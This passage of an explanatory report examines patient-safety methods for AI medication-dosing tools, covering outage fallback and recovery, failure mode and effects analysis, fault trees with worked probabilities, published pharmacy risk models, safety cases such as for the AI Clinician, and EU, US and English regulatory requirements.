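| First 4 hours | Fixed dose limits stay on, pharmacists review high-alert orders first, and orders that can safely wait do so |
| 4 to 24 hours | Extra pharmacists come in, and a substitute model takes over if it has passed the test orders |
| After 24 hours | Managers postpone some planned admissions if pharmacists can't keep up |

Drills show whether the fallback plan works. ECRI advises hospitals to rehearse realistic scenarios, including long outages and partial failures, rather than ideal recoveries. A partial failure may be harder to handle, since an AI tool that has lost only its laboratory data will still appear to work normally. A useful drill would include a night shift and record how long staff take to notice the failure, how long an urgent drug takes to reach the patient, and how many planted errors go undetected.

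Restoring the system also carries risks. Suppose a nurse gives the man with the clot his enoxaparin at 8 am and records it on paper. The electronic record comes back at 9 and shows the dose as overdue, so another nurse gives it again. An AI tool that reads the same record might also recommend the second dose.

An insulin pump can safely resume at the first valid reading partly because it logged the insulin it delivered during the gap. A hospital has no automatic log of doses recorded on paper. Before turning the AI's advice back on for a patient, staff should enter that patient's paper doses and orders and have a second person compare them with the chart. They should start with insulin, anticoagulants and any other drug for which a repeated dose could kill.

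## Risk analysis, safety cases and legal requirements

A fallback plan covers only the failures its writers thought of. Hospitals can look for others with risk analysis, which they borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They can then explain in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable. EU, US and English rules call for some of this work, but none explicitly requires a second check on every dose that AI suggests.

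### Scoring what could go wrong

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team maps a process step by step, then lists how each step could fail and what would happen to the patient. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

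The table shows invented scores for an AI tool that suggests an enoxaparin dose for the man with the clot.

| Failure | Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model overlooks his kidneys and suggests two doses a day | 8 | 5 | 7 | 280 |
| Suggested times clash with drug rounds, so doses are an hour late | 3 | 8 | 6 | 144 |
| Weight is in pounds, so the tool suggests 176 mg | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |
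| Tool gives no answer | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |

The team would be right to start with the kidneys. But it would then fix the late doses before an overdose that could kill the patient, because multiplying the scores can rank a frequent minor problem above a rare one that could be fatal.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* why the arithmetic is unsound. The scores only rank failures, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Small changes in a score also have uneven effects. Raising the severity by one point would add 48 to the total for the late doses but only 14 to the total for the overdose.

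### Combining failures in a fault tree

FMEA considers failures one at a time, so it can't show how likely several checks are to fail together, but a fault tree can. It starts with one harmful event and works back to the failures that could cause it. The event above an AND gate occurs only if everything below the gate happens, while the event above an OR gate occurs if any one item below it does. The probabilities here are again invented.

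```
Patient gets an overdose
└── AND
    ├── Tool suggests too high a dose
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── Wrong weight in the record (0.2%)
    │       └── Model overlooks kidney function (0.8%)
    ├── Physician accepts the dose (30%)
    └── Pharmacist approves the order (10%)
```

Adding the two causes under the OR gate gives a 1% chance that the tool suggests too high a dose. (The sum is very slightly too high, because both could happen at once.) Multiplying across the AND gate gives 1% × 30% × 10%, or three overdoses in 10,000 patients.

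This tree is wrong if the physician and the pharmacist both rely on the recorded weight, because neither could then catch an error in it. A wrong weight then needs its own branch leading straight to the overdose. The total becomes 0.2% + (0.8% × 30% × 10%), or about 22 overdoses in 10,000, more than seven times the original tree's total. If the two people merely tend to miss the same errors, the analyst can raise the pharmacist's miss rate with a dependence formula such as THERP's.

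A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the harmful event. In the corrected tree, the wrong weight is a minimal cut set by itself. Finding such single failures is probably the most useful thing a hospital can do with a fault tree, and it requires no probabilities.

### Fault trees for community pharmacies

The most detailed fault trees for dispensing come from a 2007–2008 project with two US pharmacy chains that had almost 12,000 branches (Cohen, Smetzer and colleagues, 2024, *Using Risk Models to Improve Safety with Dispensing High-Alert Medications*). Six pharmacists and three technicians helped build ten trees for errors involving warfarin, methotrexate, fentanyl patches and insulin.

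Warfarin comes in nine tablet strengths, and the team estimated that staff typed in the wrong dose or strength for one warfarin prescription in ten. Existing checks would catch most of these errors, but 1.83 errors per 1,000 prescriptions would still reach patients. The table shows the predicted effect of four improvements. Some of its rates are calculated from percentages in the report.

| Change | Errors reaching patients per 1,000 prescriptions | Reduction |
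|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | |
| Halve the share of inattentive checks | 1.19 | 35% |
| A second pharmacist checks 90% of the prescriptions that pharmacists enter | 0.86 | 53% |
| Counsel 80% of patients instead of 30% | 0.60 | 67% |
| Check the typed entry again after filling the prescription | 0.37 | 80% |
| All four | 0.17 | 90% |

If each change removed its share of errors independently, all four together would leave about 0.04 errors per 1,000. The model predicts more than four times as many, presumably because the changes catch some of the same errors.

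The team allowed for dependence in other ways too. It gave the repeated check a lower success rate than the first. It also assumed that pharmacists who checked their own typing would catch only 10% of mix-ups between similar insulins, while a colleague would catch 90%. The colleague would still miss some, because a handwritten "Humalog" that looks like "NovoLog" can mislead both readers.

More checking would do little to catch wrong or unsuitable doses of fentanyl patches, which contain a strong opioid, unless it gave staff new information, as reweighing a patient does. The pharmacies would catch only 27% of these doses, mainly because staff rarely knew what opioids the patient had taken before. Asking for that history when the prescription arrives would raise the figure to 56%, and asking again during more frequent counselling would raise it to 84%.

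Some of the predictions are too good to believe. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a hard stop on warfarin prescriptions for more than one dose a day would cut the errors reaching patients from 1.34 in ten million to one in a trillion. That rate is possible only if the hard stop almost never fails. If it were broken without anyone noticing 0.5% of the time, the rate would be at least 670 in a trillion.

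Most of the rates in the trees are estimates by the nine staff. The researchers later interviewed 11 other pharmacists and changed only two of the 569 rates as a result. However, the interviews covered only about a third of the human error rates. The check was also not fully independent, because the interviewers began by giving the pharmacists the same general error rates that had guided the original team.

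Cohen and colleagues reply that the alternative to such modelling is to assume the system is safe and wait for accidents. That justifies building the trees, but not trusting their exact numbers. The comparison between fentanyl and warfarin is more dependable than any single rate, because it follows from what the pharmacists could and couldn't see.

### A model with a measured detection rate

*Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals' Guidelines* (Jones, Franklin and colleagues, 2021) uses trial data for the step that Cohen's team had to guess. Its model covers UK nurses preparing intravenous voriconazole, an antifungal drug. It tracks whether a second nurse detects each error and, if not, whether the error harms the patient and how badly.

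Jones and colleagues estimate from three randomised trials of nurse double checks that 77.5% of errors go undetected (95% confidence interval 71.8% to 83.7%). This estimate allows for checks that nurses skip. They also assume that 90.4% of undetected errors do no harm. Of every 1,000 errors, 775 would therefore reach patients and about 74 would cause harm.

Pharmacists comparing a label with a prescription may catch errors much more reliably than nurses preparing an infusion. But if the repeated check in Cohen's warfarin model stopped only 22.5% of the remaining errors, 1.42 errors per 1,000 prescriptions would reach patients instead of 0.37. A hospital should therefore measure its own detection rate, for example with planted errors, before it puts a number in the tree.

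Jones and colleagues built the model to evaluate instructions they had rewritten for clarity after watching nurses misunderstand the old ones. Over five years and 20,000 doses, the model predicts that harmful errors would fall from 1,202 to 792, about a third. This is a larger proportional reduction than the double check provides, and the rewriting cost only about £6,300. The error rates came from a simulation with an unfamiliar drug, so the benefit in routine work may be smaller. Even so, a hospital with a confusing AI dosing screen should consider redesigning it before adding another checker.

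### Two teams, two lists

Shebl and colleagues tested FMEA by having two teams analyse the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, at two hospitals in one English NHS trust. The teams mapped mostly the same steps. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams' scores also differed so much that they would have fixed different problems first.

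The small overlap suggests that both teams missed many failures. Each team found 17 of the other's 50, or about a third. If the teams worked independently and all failures were equally easy to think of, each list of 50 would contain about a third of all failures, for a total of about 147. Together the teams found 83, so about 64 would be on neither list. The true number could be higher, since two teams are likely to think of the same obvious failures.

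The researchers also compared the lists with 22 incidents staff had reported over three years. Nine were of kinds neither team had listed, and seven of those were omitted doses. A consultant reviewing the lists pointed out that the lists also left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight. Omissions and wrong weights are also serious risks with AI advice.

Staff report so few errors that the incident database is a poor standard for judging the teams' probability scores. It is better evidence of what the teams overlooked, because the omitted doses it records did happen.

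Defenders of FMEA can argue that the discussion matters more than the score, and Shebl and colleagues largely agree. They consider it useful for physicians, nurses and pharmacists to map a process together, but see no need to score possible failures. They also warn that a team may start trying to lower the scores instead of protecting patients.

This defence is persuasive, but the team can still miss failures. A hospital can reduce that risk by giving the team its incident reports and audits. It can also combine the lists of two separate teams. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) used two teams to analyse dispensing at a Sri Lankan hospital. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) had experts use four language models to suggest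 failures in radiotherapy planning. The same approach might help with medicines, although a model may overlook its own typical mistakes.

### Few analyses of AI medication tools

Published risk analyses of AI medication tools appear to be rare. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of the literature on AI in pharmacy, found a large gap in research on specific risks to patients and concluded that listing every risk is probably impossible because the technology changes quickly.

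*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) identified 178 failures in a language model's medication reviews for 148 patients and sorted them into five categories. It separated the reason for each failure from the form it took. A clinician then rated the harm likely to result if someone acted on the advice without checking it.

The researchers studied failures that had already occurred, so this was not an FMEA. But a team could improve an FMEA by using these observed failures in place of some of its guesses about what goes wrong. The harm ratings also suit a fault tree, because they describe the AI's errors before any second reader could catch them.

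### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A hospital might claim that its AI tool is safe for suggesting enoxaparin doses to physicians who treat adults on general wards. It would then have to show that the tool receives current weights and kidney results, that fixed limits block extreme doses, and that pharmacists still catch errors when the tool is wrong. The hospital could test the last point by planting errors in the tool's suggestions. This evidence would not show that the tool is safe for children, who fall outside the stated use.

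Researchers have worked through part of this process for the AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the right balance between the two treatments is still debated, which makes it hard to define a wrong dose.

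In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four decisions that looked clearly dangerous and used past intensive-care records to count how often clinicians had made them.

| Dangerous decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor for low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
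| Maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and signs of low fluid volume | 661 | 53.9% |
| Maximum fluid despite signs of overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician learned from these records through reinforcement learning, in which software searches for the decisions that earn the most reward. Its original reward depended only on whether patients survived for 90 days. Festor and colleagues added a penalty for each dangerous decision and retrained the system.

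Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made 21,489 dangerous decisions. The original AI would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians and 6% fewer than the original. (The counts for clinicians in the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the stated total. Some decisions may fit two scenarios, or the total may be a slip, in which case the retrained AI made 16% fewer than the clinicians.)

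Retraining helped only modestly, and nearly 19,000 dangerous recommendations remained. A penalty discourages a decision but doesn't prevent it. Because the researchers defined each danger with measurements such as blood pressure, fixed rules could catch every one of these recommendations, provided the measurements were correct. A dose cap would prevent the two kinds of overdose. For the two kinds of undertreatment, the software would have to call a clinician, since blocking a recommendation to do nothing doesn't treat the patient.

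Some of the clinicians' decisions may also have been right. A patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure, and some dying patients probably remained in the data despite the researchers' attempts to exclude them. The study compared recommendations with past records and did not measure whether following the recommendations would have helped anyone.

The totals also can't show how well the AI would work as a second reader, because it may make the same mistakes as the clinicians it learned from. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient. A full safety case would also need bedside tests with the staff who would use the advice.

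### Europe permits redundancy

The EU's AI Act classes AI medical devices as "high-risk" if they need an outside assessment before sale. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject their output and stop them safely. Someone must be able to step in, but the article doesn't require anyone to check each dose. It requires two people to confirm a result only when a system remotely identifies people from biometric data such as their faces.

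Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Manufacturers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. This wording makes redundancy optional, so manufacturers could try to meet the robustness requirement in another way.

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new start dates for high-risk systems, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

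### The United States relies on the clinician's ability to check

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must advise health professionals, not patients, and must let them independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Under guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA generally doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

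The exemption treats the clinician as a possible second reader but doesn't require them to check anything. Qazi's trial in Pakistan suggests this protection is weak, even when physicians have been trained to evaluate AI output.

Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption may need FDA review, but no general rule requires it to have a second check. Requirements for particular products can be stricter, as with the insulin controller rule. Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires a second reader in its first two phases, but it binds only that company.

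### England requires a safety case

Two standards cover clinical risk in health software used by the NHS in England. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. Both require a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a written safety case.

Neither standard explicitly requires redundancy. Both require organisations to control unacceptable risks but let them choose the controls. If a hospital records in its log that a wrong weight could cause a fatal overdose, it might add an absolute dose limit, weigh patients again or stop using the tool for that drug. In practice, the standards may require a second check if nothing else would make the risk acceptable.

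The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its report on 10 September 2026. According to an opinion piece in The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies* (Marshall, 2026), the Commission told the government that health professionals still need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI. The report is advice, so it can't itself require hospitals to add redundancy.

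A hospital's safety case may count pharmacists' review of every order, including those the AI has passed, as a redundant check, while managers expect the AI to save pharmacists time. Unless the hospital tells pharmacists which orders they must read and gives them time to do it, the safety case may rely on a check that nobody is doing.
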